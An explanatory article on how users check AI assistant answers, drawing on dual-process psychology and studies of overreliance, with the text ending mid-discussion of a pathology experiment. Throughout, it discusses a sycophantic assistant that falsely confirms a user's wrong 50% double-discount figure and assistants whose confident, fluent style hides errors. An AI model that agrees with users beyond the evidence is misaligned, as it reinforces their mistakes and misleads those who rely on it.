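# Deliberate and Intuitive Checking of AI Answers by Users

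## What does it mean to check an AI answer intuitively or deliberately?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT give answers that are nearly always fluent but sometimes wrong. Verification, or checking, is any process by which a user assesses whether an answer is right before relying on it. Psychologists distinguish intuitive thinking, in which a response comes to mind without effort, from deliberate thinking, in which a person holds several things in mind and works through them. Checking can be intuitive or deliberate, and users often do not check at all.

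A shop sells coats at 20% off, and a voucher takes a further 30% off at the till. A shopper believes this makes 50% off and asks an AI assistant to confirm it. The assistant says yes, but the correct figure is 44%. On a $100 coat, the first discount leaves $80, and the second takes off 30% of that $80, or $24, so the shopper pays $56. In general, discounts of a and b leave a fraction (1 − a)(1 − b) of the price, so the combined discount is a + b − ab. Adding the percentages overstates the discount by ab, which here is six percentage points.

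Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, as a shopper would by believing the assistant's reply. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define it somewhat more broadly, to include handing a system a task that it should not have. They insist that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, which separates it from trust. For example, a user in a hurry may act on an answer that they only half believe. The term therefore doesn't specify how the shopper came to accept the yes.

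The reply also agrees with what the shopper already thought. An agreeable (or sycophantic) assistant endorses the user's view or action more than the evidence warrants. One wrong yes does not show that an assistant is agreeable, since a model that got the arithmetic wrong would give the same reply. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant gave the correct answer, 44%, to a user who asked without suggesting a figure. Either way, the shopper has received a false confirmation, an AI answer that repeats the user's own error and so reinforces it. Ibrahim and colleagues count sycophancy among the features of language models that can lead to overreliance, because it reinforces existing beliefs and discourages critical evaluation. Their position paper relies on other people's studies for this claim, and how much less users check when the assistant agrees is a separate empirical question.

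### System 1, System 2 and working memory

Dual-process theories divide thinking into intuitive processes (System 1) and deliberate ones (System 2). Shane Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) gives an example of each. Recognising that the person who has just entered the classroom is your maths teacher uses System 1, because it happens at once and without effort. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator uses System 2, because the answer, 138.43, doesn't spring to mind and has to be worked out by following a procedure.

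Some problems are more awkward because they have a proper solution but also bring a wrong one to mind straight away. Frederick built his Cognitive Reflection Test from three of them. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the answer is 5 cents. In the second, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say how long it took to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days instead of the correct 47. Frederick describes the test as a measure of the ability or disposition to reflect and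 hold back the first response.

He collected answers from 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. A third got nothing right and 17% got all three; even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology only 48% did. There are signs that the wrong answer really does come first. In the margins of the test sheets people had often crossed out 10 cents next to the correct 5, and never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents also estimated that 92% of people would solve the problem, against an estimate of 62% from those who got it right, so the error seems to have come with little warning that the problem was tricky. (The items need some arithmetic as well, so a low score can reflect weak number skills as much as a failure to reflect.)

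The discount question has the same structure as the bat-and-ball problem. People immediately think of adding twenty and thirty, but a few seconds of arithmetic show that this is wrong. Unlike someone solving the bat-and-ball problem alone, the shopper has had that first answer confirmed.

The psychologists Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define deliberate thinking as thinking that needs working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Intuitive processes do not need it. They tie deliberate thinking to hypothetical thinking, the ability to set aside what one believes and try out a supposition. To test the 50%, the shopper has to stop treating it as settled, imagine a $100 coat, and keep the $80 in mind while taking 30% of it. Theorists disagree about whether the two kinds of process run side by side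 or one after the other, but the definition does not depend on which view is right.

Evans and Stanovich have replaced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism when there are many, from face recognition to practised skill. The older labels are far more familiar and do no harm as long as readers remember this objection.

The definition is useful to experimenters because it suggests a way to interfere with deliberation. If deliberation needs working memory, a second task that fills working memory, such as remembering a pattern of dots, should hamper deliberation and leave intuition mostly unaffected. Evans and Stanovich point to experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Under a memory load or a short deadline, people relied less on logic and more on whether they already found the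 conclusion believable. If the load had only made the task harder, one would expect more guessing, and guesses would not lean towards believable conclusions.

### Why speed, effort and accuracy do not settle it

Deliberate thinking is usually slower and more effortful than intuitive thinking and, on problems like the bat and the ball, is more often right. These features are correlates of deliberate thinking rather than its definition, and they don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases.

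Someone who has priced stock for years may see the assistant agree that 20% off followed by 30% off makes 50% off, and know at a glance that 50% is too high. This check is intuitive, quick, effortless and correct. A conscientious shopper might instead write down $100, take off 20% to get $80, then take off 30% of the original price to get $50, and conclude that the assistant was right. That check was slow and laborious and occupied working memory throughout, but it was wrong because the shopper already believed, mistakenly, that both discounts apply to the original price.

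Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to believe that System 1 is always to blame for bias and System 2 is always responsible for correct answers. They say it is also a fallacy to believe that fast thinking must be System 1. They note that deliberate reasoning can be slow and careful or quick and casual. A shopper who takes two seconds to think "but thirty per cent of eighty isn't thirty" has still deliberated. Effort also varies, partly with personality, since some people enjoy thinking hard and others avoid it.

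The reliability of an intuitive check depends a good deal on the environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign when it contains useful cues that the person has practised responding to, and hostile when it has no such cues or when someone arranges the cues for their own advantage, as advertisers do. The stock pricer has practised on thousands of double discounts, but most users have no such practice with the subjects they ask about. They may still feel that an answer "sounds right", but that feeling is useful only if right answers sound different from wrong ones. The way an answer sounds can also mislead them. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that language models tend to write fluently and confidently by default, so users may mistake polish for reliability.

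### No check, an intuitive check and a deliberate check

Suppose three shoppers ask the AI about the coat, and all three accept its "yes" and expect to pay $50. The first accepts the answer without checking it. The second reads it and feels that it is right because 20 and 30 make 50. The third does the calculation but wrongly uses the original price. All three overrely on the AI, and a researcher who recorded only their final answers would count them as the same.

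The deliberate check differs from the other two cases because it occupied working memory. A shopper who did not check is harder to tell apart from one who checked intuitively and found nothing wrong, since both accept the reply within seconds and may have nothing to report afterwards. If the assistant had given a strange reply, such as confirming a total discount of 85%, the shopper who was checking intuitively would probably have hesitated, while the one who was not checking would still have gone to the till.

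Surveys of users tend to blur these states, which matters when interpreting their figures. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025 about how they deal with made-up content in answers from large language models (the technology behind AI assistants). Of the 187 respondents who used such models, 38% said they always verify the information, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Several said they go by feel, and one wrote, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct".

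The 38% figure probably overestimates how many people check everything. The researchers recruited through their university's channels, LinkedIn and e-mail, and showed respondents an example of a made-up answer, which visibly shook some of them. Some who said they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on AI-written summaries, which is one reason to be cautious about self-reports in general.

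In a larger American survey, far fewer users said that they always verified AI answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 adults in May 2025 who used an AI system at least once a month, in a sample drawn to be representative of the population. Only 14 said that they always verified answers and 39 that they never did, while the other 94.7% said that they sometimes did. The share who always verified was some twenty-seven times as high among the German-speaking users, probably because the questions were worded differently. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven named steps, including looking for more information online, reviewing the sources that the assistant gave, and talking to a friend or an expert. Saying that you always take a named step is a much stronger claim than saying that you always verify answers in general.

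None of the seven steps takes place in the user's head, either. The stock pricer who sees at a glance that 50% is wrong could not tick any of them, and neither could a shopper who redoes the sum mentally, even though that is a deliberate check. So "never verifies" in a survey of this kind can cover all three states. The same respondents were also asked whether they skip fact-checking unless the information seems obviously false, and on average they neither agreed nor disagreed. Anyone who works that way is always checking intuitively and using the result to decide when to check further.

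### Deciding to check, and checking

For the respondent with the gut instinct, "gut" could describe how they judge the answer or how they decide whether to check it. These are separate steps, and each can be intuitive or deliberate.

Someone who asks an AI for a pancake recipe and stops at "two cups of salt" has checked the answer intuitively. They noticed the quantity while reading, without having decided to examine the recipe.

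A user can decide deliberately to check an AI answer and then check it intuitively. For example, a manager has forty AI-written product descriptions to approve before lunch. She thinks carefully about which mistakes could cost the firm money and decides that the descriptions need at least a look. She then skims them for anything that sounds off, giving little thought to any one description.

The reverse, an intuitive decision followed by a deliberate check, is common among people who check out of habit. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% work-related output. Many described this as a standing practice rather than a reaction to a suspicious answer. One, who had seen chatbots get calculus wrong, wrote, "I always recheck final results or step by step calculations". Such a person starts rechecking automatically,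 without considering whether the particular answer needs it, but then works through the arithmetic deliberately. The habit may well have begun with a considered decision months or years earlier. A gut feeling can also lead to a deliberate check, though the two kinds of thinking are harder to distinguish in that case, because the sense that an answer is odd is both an intuitive check and the prompt for the deliberate one.

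Finally, both the decision whether to check and the check itself can be deliberate. A respondent to Ryser and colleagues described weighing how much harm a wrong answer could do, how well their own knowledge would let them judge it, and how illogical it seemed. Someone might reason this way about whether to check the dose of a medicine, then compare the assistant's figure with the package leaflet.

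Users may also leave an answer unchecked, either by default or after some thought. If the double discount applies to a $3 pair of socks, the error is 18 cents, and a shopper may sensibly conclude that the calculation is not worth doing. This is reasoned delegation, a considered decision not to check because the effort of checking outweighs the expected benefit. The shopper has used System 2 to decide whether to check, but not to work out the discount.

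One experiment shows why it helps to distinguish the decision to check an answer from the check itself. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could consult anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two people opened websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened such a site, but people who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one.

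That pattern suggests that most participants were not deciding afresh each time whether to check. They may still have thought about it, since someone could consider the matter at the first question and then stick to a policy, and a record of browser tabs would look the same either way. The question itself also made some difference, as participants looked elsewhere more often when they thought it was hard for the chatbot.

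The number of ordinary websites that people visited did not predict whether they got the answer right. However, Yazan and colleagues had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so participants who searched were likely to meet the same error again. Searching might well have helped with questions where the results were less misleading. Familiarity with AI and chatbots showed a different pattern from trust. It did not predict who would look at other websites, but when the chatbot was wrong, people with more familiarity were more likely to find the right answer.

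## How does dual-process theory explain what happens when someone reads an AI answer?

The shopper with the double discount reads the assistant's "yes" and heads for the till. Dual-process theory allows several explanations. Perhaps nothing prompted the shopper to think, or the figure seemed slightly odd and the shopper let it go. The shopper may also have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing, or have thought it over and become more convinced of the wrong answer. The explanation may differ between users, or for one user on different days, and what would help depends on which one applies.

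### Deliberate correction

In the best-known version of dual-process theory, which psychologists call default-interventionist, intuition supplies an answer by default and deliberation corrects it afterwards, if at all. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic*, explain that such theories predict two patterns when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. Typical reasoners will either give the wrong answer and stay with it, or give it first and reach the right one after some thought.

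One possible trigger for that further thought is the feeling of rightness, the immediate confidence that accompanies an answer. In experiments that Valerie Thompson and colleagues published from 2011 onwards, people gave a quick first answer, rated how right it felt and then had time to reconsider. They spent little time reconsidering answers that felt right and seldom changed them, but they thought for longer about answers that felt less right and changed those more often. Wang and Thompson, in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, describe the same pattern across several kinds of reasoning problem, including syllogisms and problems about probability.

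The feeling that an answer is right can be strong even when the answer is wrong. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, trace this feeling to cues such as fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. Answers that come quickly feel right whether or not they are. Fluency seems to cause the confidence, because experimenters can change how certain people are by varying the delay between a problem and a proposed solution. In most of this research, people judge answers they produced themselves, so the experiment with proposed solutions is closer to reading an AI answer.

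The shopper already feels that 50% is right before the assistant replies, because 20 and 30 are easy to add. The reply arrives within seconds, in confident prose, and gives the same figure, which should strengthen that feeling. The agreement also removes the other usual prompt for deliberation, which is conflict. If the assistant had said 44%, the shopper would have had two figures to reconcile. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives an example of conflict prompting thought: someone hears that a new colleague is called Sue, assumes that Sue is a woman, and then hears that the colleague is a man. The surprise is enough to make them start thinking, perhaps about whether they misheard the name.

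If deliberate correction is the right account, users should quickly and confidently accept answers that match their own, and they should catch more errors when the assistant's answer differs. A memory load that hampers deliberation should barely change how often users accept agreeing answers, because agreement keeps deliberation from starting. The load should do more harm when the assistant disagrees, because then there is deliberation to disrupt.

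People who start to deliberate can also stop too soon. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people rated their confidence every few seconds while working on a problem. Early on, they gave only answers they were confident in, but as time passed they sometimes gave answers they were only 20% sure of, even though they could have said "I don't know". Similarly, a shopper who starts working out the discount and gets confused may accept the assistant's answer of 50% without really believing it.

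### What could start deliberation?

De Neys thinks that the traditional theory cannot explain how people know when to deliberate, and he blames two of its assumptions. The first, which he calls exclusivity, is that some responses can come only from deliberation. The second is that a switch turns deliberation on when it is needed.

Together they make the explanation circular. According to the traditional theory, deliberation starts when the intuitive answer conflicts with the deliberate one. But the shopper can't notice that 50% conflicts with 44% before working out the 44%, and working it out is the deliberation the theory is supposed to explain.

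De Neys considers and rejects several explanations of how people switch from intuition to deliberation. One is that a low-effort kind of deliberation runs all the time and monitors intuitive answers. This would make effortful deliberation unnecessary if it could find the right answer, and otherwise it would have nothing to compare the intuitive answer with. A third system that compares the outputs of the other two has the same problem, because it needs the deliberate output first. (This "System 3" is unrelated to the one in Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory, which is AI.) If both systems ran all the time, people would be thinking hard about everything, and the fast system's answer couldn't be relied on until the slow system had finished. The last explanation is that people switch only when something external makes them. De Neys grants that this is coherent, but it doesn't explain how some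 people solve the bat-and-ball problem unaided.

The feeling of rightness avoids the circularity because it requires only one answer and a sense of how easily that answer came to mind. But it can be unreliable. If ease is the main cue, people will deliberate about answers that come with difficulty and miss fluent errors, such as those AI assistants produce.

In a reply to De Neys, Dewey defends a weaker form of exclusivity, in which people are merely more likely to respond intuitively when the correct response is hard to notice, and more likely to deliberate when something makes it stand out. For instance, a price tag that read "30% off the reduced price" might make the shopper think, even before anyone has calculated the correct answer, 44%. This weaker claim seems to avoid the circularity. It also places much of the explanation in how the shop or the assistant words things, rather than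 in the user's mind.

### Intuitive error detection

De Neys's solution is to drop exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the right answer. In his account, intuition can produce the right answer as well as the tempting wrong one, and deliberation starts when two intuitions conflict.

Much of the evidence comes from problems like this one, which Bago and De Neys used. At an event with 1,000 people, five are professional boxers and most of the others are IT technicians. You are looking for someone described only as strong. The description suggests a boxer, but the proportions make a technician more likely. Participants answered at once, then answered again with no time limit. Bago and De Neys tried to keep deliberation out of the first answer. In one experiment they only asked for a quick response, and in three others they imposed a short deadline, a memory load, or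 both. People's first answers were often correct, quick and highly confident, and the results hardly varied across the four experiments.

Bago and De Neys also question the older evidence that the wrong answer comes first. The crossed-out answers on Frederick's test sheets show that some people begin with the error, but he did not report how many. According to De Neys's review, people who end up with the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem and others like it often gave it from the start. In one large study he cites, deadlines and memory loads reduced accuracy on a range of such problems only from 62% to 52%, so deliberation helps, but less than the traditional theory predicts.

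The shopper got the answer wrong, so the evidence about people who make errors is more relevant. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance (10% against 9%), but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. If the large tray has 11 red marbles instead, it has both more red marbles and the better chance. People who choose wrongly on conflict problems like the first version tend to take longer and feel less confident than they do on control problems like the second, even when a deadline or cognitive load limits their deliberation. They seem to sense that something is wrong but don't act on it.

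Some studies have failed to find this effect, and it is a little hard to reconcile with Frederick's observation that people who answered 10 cents thought nearly everyone would solve the problem. People may, however, lose a little confidence in their answer and still think the question is easy. It is also unclear whether the sense of error helps. Ackerman and Thompson report that people felt more strongly that they had made a mistake after wrong answers than after right ones, but those experiments didn't let them revise their answers, so nobody knows whether they would have.

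De Neys has turned the idea into a simple model. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two competing intuitions. When they are about equally strong, uncertainty is high. Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it again, for example because the person has found a reason to dismiss one of the intuitions.

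De Neys does not discuss AI, but the model extends to it easily if we assume the assistant's "yes" strengthens the intuition it agrees with. The figures below, including the threshold of 0.65, are invented.

| User | Strength of "50%" before and after the "yes" | Strength of "less than 50%" | U before | U after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half remembers that discounts don't add up | 0.7, then 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
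| Prices stock for a living | 0.3, then 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Has no idea | 0, then 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The assistant's reply stops the first user from doing the sum. But the stock pricer was sure that 50% was too high, so a confident "yes" gives them a reason to think again. The third user had no intuition and would have had to work out the answer, but the assistant supplied an intuition. So an agreeable reply might make people who know little deliberate less and people who know a lot deliberate more.

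The formula is probably too simple, as De Neys says. In it, two equally weak intuitions produce as much uncertainty as two equally strong ones, although hardly anyone would stop to think about the weak ones. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, so that two intuitions of 0.1 would score 0.01 and two of 0.9 would score 0.81. Taken literally, though, the new formula gives someone with no intuition zero uncertainty, while the model requires the maximum.

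Few experiments have tested the model's central prediction, that changing the relative strengths of two intuitions changes how much people deliberate. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* tested it with 263 participants, who solved problems like the one about the boxers. Some of the descriptions suggested two occupations instead of one, which added a further conflict and led participants to deliberate more.

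If users detect errors intuitively, they should often be slower and less confident when they accept a wrong AI answer than when they accept a right one, even under a memory load. This should hold only for users with some relevant knowledge. Practice with double discounts might also help the shopper more than advice to think harder, because practice can turn a calculation into an intuition. De Neys considers this plausible but says there is little direct evidence for it.

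An assistant's arguments may persuade users to abandon a correct intuition. De Neys mentions an experiment in which people who gave correct first answers often struggled to justify them until they had time to deliberate. A shopper who feels that 50% is too high but can't say why might well defer to an assistant that offers an explanation.

### Epistemic vigilance

A related theory from the study of communication is epistemic vigilance, the term Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced in 2010 for how people evaluate what others tell them, weighing both who is speaking and how well the claim fits what they already believe. Kubsch (2026) applies the theory to AI in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*. He argues that a fast plausibility check runs on every message and cannot be switched off. As evidence he cites experiments in which readers slowed down at statements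 that contradicted what they knew, even when the task told them to ignore the contradiction. The fast check estimates how much scrutiny the claim needs, and effortful checking begins only when that estimate passes a threshold.

If Kubsch is right, a shopper who reads the reply always checks it intuitively, whether or not they notice. Only someone who doesn't take the reply in, such as a user who pastes it straight into an email, would not check it at all.

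A check that always runs may still work poorly, because it compares the claim only with the beliefs that the message brings to mind. If a shopper has mistakenly added discounts of 20% and 30%, the answer "Yes, 50% off" brings that sum to mind and matches it, so the answer seems right. The same mistake would make the correct answer look wrong.

The style of the answer causes a second problem, because readers take fluent and confident prose as a sign of competence. Kubsch gives the example of a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. An assistant might reply that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some of its energy is lost at each bounce. The terminology is correct but the explanation is wrong, since gravity returns that energy as the ball falls. The ball actually loses energy as heat and sound when it deforms against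 the floor. The student may find nothing in the answer that contradicts what they know, yet be unable to make it fit. Kubsch thinks that this uncertainty is a reason to look further, but that people often ignore it because the wording is impressive. Readers therefore need to act on their doubt as well as have the relevant knowledge.

Mercier has argued, from the same theory, that people are generally hard to deceive. Kubsch replies that this holds between humans because confident speakers lose reputation when they turn out to be wrong, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. Developers train language models towards answers that readers prefer, which produces a confident style without any such penalty for being wrong.

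This claim seems right about a single answer but overstated about assistants in general. People do learn from an assistant's past mistakes. One participant in *Verification Without Distrust*, for example, rechecks every calculation after seeing chatbots get calculus wrong. Kubsch's paper is also a theoretical argument about science education, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the disposition to act on doubt when an AI is confidently wrong, the case that matters most for his argument.

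### Reasoned delegation

Whether reasoned delegation makes sense depends on how serious an error would be. The mistake that cost 18 cents on a pair of socks would cost $120 on a $2,000 sofa, so a sensible shopper would do the sum for the sofa. The account therefore predicts that people check more when an error would be serious and less when checking is difficult. It also predicts that asking them to think harder will change little, because they have already thought it through.

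Kubsch describes a physicist who took two weeks to finish a calculation with an AI that would have taken months without one. The physicist checked the steps where experience suggested that the AI's reasoning might fail and accepted the rest. Checking every step would have meant redoing the whole calculation, which would have saved no time.

Kubsch holds that people should be judged by how they use the evidence they have. Whether or not a claim turns out to be true, someone has judged well if they accept it because nothing they know counts against it, and badly if they accept it because it was stated confidently. By this standard, overreliance is sometimes reasonable.

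An agreeable assistant can still mislead a user who reasons well, because its agreement looks like evidence. Suppose the shopper thinks there is a 70% chance that 50% is the right figure. If an assistant says "yes" to 95% of right figures and 10% of wrong ones, its "yes" should raise the shopper's confidence to about 96%. If a second assistant says "yes" to 95% of right figures but also to 80% of wrong ones, its "yes" should raise that confidence only to about 73%. A shopper who mistakes the second assistant for the first will decide not to check because they misjudged the assistant, not because they failed to think.

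Users can also delegate the checking by asking a second assistant whether the first was right. Kubsch points out that they then have to decide whether to accept the second answer, so they have only postponed the judgement.

Reasoned delegation and habit are hard to tell apart by watching what people do. A shopper may check AI answers about expensive purchases but not cheap ones without ever having weighed the effort of checking against the risk of error, and anyone who skipped a check can say afterwards that it wasn't worth it. So checking more when the stakes are higher is consistent with reasoned delegation but doesn't prove it.

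### Motivated reasoning

Deliberation can also support the wrong answer. According to De Neys, people can use it to hold back an intuition or work out a new answer step by step, but also to look for an argument for an intuition they already have. Motivated reasoning gives them a reason to look only for arguments on that side, as when the shopper wants the coat for $50 or doesn't want to have been wrong.

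Such a shopper might reason that both discounts are percentages of the same price, so together they take off half, and become more confident in the wrong answer. If the assistant explains its "yes", the shopper doesn't have to come up with the argument.

In De Neys's model, an argument that supports an intuition strengthens it. If it was already the stronger of two competing intuitions, uncertainty falls and deliberation stops. If the person looks for an argument and can't find one, the intuition weakens and they keep deliberating. More thought should therefore be more likely to entrench an error when people can easily find arguments for it. In the discount example, those arguments run out quickly because anyone who does the sum properly will find the mistake. Entrenchment seems more likely when someone asks an assistant whether they were right in a quarrel with a colleague, because they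 will find plenty of arguments for their own side and an agreeable assistant can supply more.

If deliberation mostly corrects errors, extra time to think should help users reject a wrong answer that matches their beliefs. If users instead engage in motivated reasoning, using the time to defend what they believe, they should become more confident in the error, and a memory load might even protect them by limiting deliberation. A rise in confidence alone would not show motivated reasoning. Ackerman and Thompson note that confidence tends to rise as people work on a problem, whatever they would like the answer to be. An experiment would need to compare these users with people who have no stake in the answer.

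### Are there two systems at all?

This explanation assumes that intuition and deliberation are worth distinguishing. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that the division into two systems is a mistake. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, cite them among critics who object that features such as speed and effort don't reliably occur together and reveal little about the underlying processes. If a check can be quick but effortful, or slow but careless, it is unclear why there should be exactly two kinds of check.

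Evans and Stanovich answer part of this objection by basing their definition on working memory and treating speed and effort only as correlates, but they don't settle where the boundary lies. De Neys concedes that no particular deadline or memory load marks the point at which deliberation begins, so an experimenter can never be certain that participants did none. For the same reason, he says, no experiment could conclusively refute exclusivity, because a defender can always say that people who answered correctly under a deadline had deliberated a little.

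Forst and Glöckner tested whether the two kinds of thinking need different explanations. They gave 128 people 60 choices between two stocks, each with predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown. They asked some participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the others to reflect and take their time. Those told to reflect took longer, felt they had decided more consciously and made better choices, but showed no sign of having switched to step-by-step rules. For most people in both groups, the best-fitting model was one in which all the pieces of evidence influence each other at once until they form a coherent interpretation.

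That result counts against the idea that deliberation always means following rules, but it may not carry over to the discount. In the stock task, people saw all the information at once and were asked to weigh it, whereas the discount has to be worked out step by step. The experiment also relied only on instructions, with no deadline or memory load. Its result is more relevant to a user who weighs an AI answer against other opinions than to one who recalculates it.

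Another reply is that much of the theory doesn't depend on there being two systems. De Neys says that his criticisms and his model apply equally if intuition and deliberation differ only in degree, and Ackerman and Thompson say the same of the feeling of rightness. Some checks of an AI answer need more working memory than others, and researchers can study what leads users to make the more demanding ones without settling how many systems the mind has.

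### Visible effort as an intuitive cue

People also judge an answer by how much thought seems to have gone into it. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (2025), De Neys and Raoelison asked participants to rate imaginary people from short descriptions. One person "follows their intuition" and spends little time or effort on a problem, while another "reflects deeply" and spends a lot of both. Some descriptions also said the person's answers were very accurate or very inaccurate.

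Participants rated the slow reasoner more highly. The preference was strongest when the description didn't mention accuracy, which suggests that people partly use effort to guess accuracy. But it persisted when De Neys and Raoelison gave both reasoners the same accuracy score of 95%, and when they reworded the description to say that the intuitive person did not need to spend much time. It also appeared in France and India. In one study, participants could bet on who would solve a problem and earn a £1 bonus if they were right, and 76.8% chose the accurate slow reasoner while 21.6% chose the equally accurate fast one.

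The preference seems to be largely intuitive, although reflection strengthened it. It persisted when participants had about six seconds to give their rating while remembering a pattern of crosses. In the most demanding version, when the reasoners' accuracy was unstated, the ratings of the slow and fast reasoners differed by 1.89 points on an 11-point scale under these constraints and by 2.80 points without them.

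This result is limited in scope. The problems were meant to be complex and to have objective answers, whereas *Deciding to be authentic* (2022) found that people favour intuition when being authentic matters to the choice. The participants also read descriptions of how a human thinks, without seeing any answers.

Still, the finding suggests how an AI answer might pass an intuitive check. If the assistant pauses and then shows several lines of working that end in 50%, the shopper may take the effort as a sign of quality and accept the figure more readily than a bare "yes". A shopper who reads the working could also spot that it calculates the second discount from the original price. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, that researchers still need to find out what effect long explanations, as opposed to quick answers, have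 on people's trust in AI.

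## Do people check less when the assistant agrees with them?

People settle on an answer faster when an AI has just agreed with it. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to each diagnose eight imaginary patients from short descriptions of their symptoms. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then gave an AI recommendation, which confirmed the participant's choice for four patients and contradicted it for the other four. Participants then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

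Across the 648 trials, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the assistant contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when the assistant confirmed it. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to make the final choice after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. A few very long pauses, one of them 172 seconds, inflate these averages. A statistical model better suited to such skewed times gives estimates of 4.7 and 2.6 seconds, with decisions taking 1.82 times as long after a contradiction.

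It is hard to know how much of that two-second difference came from checking. Timing started only after the recording ended, so it excluded any thinking participants did while listening. After a confirmation, they only had to click the same option again, whereas after a contradiction they had to choose between two diagnoses, which takes time even for someone who doesn't examine the recommendation.

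The experiment also had no condition in which people reconsidered without advice. Agreement may have made them quicker, or disagreement may have made them slower, or both. So the result suggests that people think less when an assistant agrees than when it disagrees, but it doesn't show whether agreement makes them think less than they would without an assistant.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers recruited most participants through their own networks and the rest at an event, where they offered a slice of pizza in return. In the full sample, 85% were under 35. The researchers also scripted the advice instead of using a live AI. Because the participants had no medical training, the researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether agreement led people to accept more wrong answers.

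### What revision rates leave out

The gap between the revision rates of 45.7% and 1.2% is large, but it is weak evidence about checking, because agreement gives people no reason to revise. When the assistant agrees, a participant who always follows its recommendations will keep the diagnosis. A participant who carefully rereads the symptoms every time will also keep it, except on the rare occasions when rereading turns up a mistake that they and the assistant both made. Both would have a revision rate close to zero in these cases. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that simple deference to the AI could explain the revision rates, taken by themselves.

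A common measure of reliance on AI has the same gap. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, describe the "switch" measure, which counts how often people who first disagreed with an AI change their answer to match it. In their experiment on skin cancer screening, they counted a switch to a wrong answer as overreliance. This measure misses false confirmation. The shopper who already believed the coat was 50% off doesn't change their answer, so relying on the assistant's wrong "yes" wouldn't count as overreliance.

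Röthlingshöfer and colleagues therefore put more weight on confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after a confirmation and fell by only 0.09 after a contradiction. They see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, since an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence from disagreement as they gained from agreement. But the small fall is an average over two groups. After a contradiction, people who kept their diagnosis became less confident by 0.36 points, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. As the arithmetic later in this section shows, people without any bias could produce much the same pattern.

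### False confirmation among pathologists

Studying what happens when the user and the assistant are both wrong requires a task with a known answer. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 specialists in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Most had over ten years' experience. They made the estimates alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was real, and it was very accurate on only about half of the images. Rosbach also co-authored the self-diagnosis experiment, so the two studies don't come from separate teams.

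In cases where the specialist and the AI were both too high or both too low, and the final estimate was still wrong, the closer the AI's figure was to the specialist's original one, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's.

A pathologist's final estimate would end up closer to the AI's when the two started close together, even if the pathologist had no preference for agreement. Suppose a pathologist always averages their own estimate with the AI's. If their first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 50%, they end up at 45%, five points from the AI. If the AI's estimate is 80%, they end up at 60%, 20 points away. To account for this, Rosbach and colleagues separately estimated how much weight the specialists gave to each figure. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of their own wrong one, the specialists gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.60 and their own 0.25. When it was further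 away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The specialists were also more confident when the AI roughly agreed with them, at 3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it did not.

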